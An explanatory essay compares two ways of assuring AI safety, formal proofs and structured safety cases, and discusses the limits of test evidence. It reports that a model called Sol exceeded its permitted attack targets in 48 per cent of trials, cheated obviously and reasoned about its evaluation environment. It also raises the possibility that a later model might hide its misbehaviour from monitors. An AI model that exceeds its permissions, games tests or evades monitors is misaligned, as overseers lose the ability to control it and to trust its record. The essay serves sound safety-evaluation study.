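Misjudging an AI system's safety can lead to injuries, so it is more serious than giving the system a wrong intelligence score, which may mislead people. In 2024 researchers proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which applies the formal standard to safety. Engineers would supply a mathematical model of the world, an exact statement of what counts as safe, and a proof that the system meets it in every situation the model allows.

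Judging a system by proof is quite practical for a simple machine. A warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and detects obstacles 1.5 metres away. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 4/4 = 1 metre. So if it brakes as soon as it detects a stationary obstacle, it will never hit one. On a wet floor it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, in which case it needs 2 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but it assumed a dry floor. It also doesn't rule out the robot parking in front of a fire exit, because the engineers defined safety only as avoiding collisions.

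Critics object mainly that the proposal would be hard to apply to a general assistant. Engineers can model and measure a robot's brakes, but to prove that a general assistant will never help cause a disaster, they would need a mathematical model of everything its advice might lead people to do, and an exact definition of harm. Supporters can reply that proofs are still worth having for narrower systems and for parts of larger ones, such as the software meant to keep an agent inside a test environment. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up on a guarantee for the whole system.

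The main alternative is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that the developers of the most capable AI models do the same. The argument begins with a claim such as "this agent will not attack other computers", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The evidence can be a test result, a record of past incidents or a proof.

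In September 2026, after a series of security incidents involving its agents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

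The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for safer training, under which developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting its tests, attack their own containment systems to find gaps, keep records that an agent cannot alter, and monitor agents closely enough to pause a run before it does harm. The guidelines cover only training, so a developer could follow all of them and have no argument that the finished model is safe to release.

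Even perfect test results are limited evidence. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to attack. Sol, without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. How reassuring this is depends partly on the number of trials. If a system misbehaves 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 clean trials are good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, but a rate just under that could still mean nearly 10,000 incidents in a million uses.

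This calculation also assumes that conditions in real use resemble those in the test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and METR saw Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But it also said that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. A safe model and one that hides its misbehaviour could both have a clean record, so a safety case needs other evidence to distinguish them. For instance, a developer could disguise tests as ordinary work, or train a model to misbehave in secret and check whether the monitors catch it.

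The two kinds of assurance can support each other. The warehouse engineers could prove that the robot will stop in time from 1.7 metres per second on any floor where it can brake at 1 metre per second squared or more. They would then have to measure its braking on wet, dusty and worn floors to find out whether the proof applies there.
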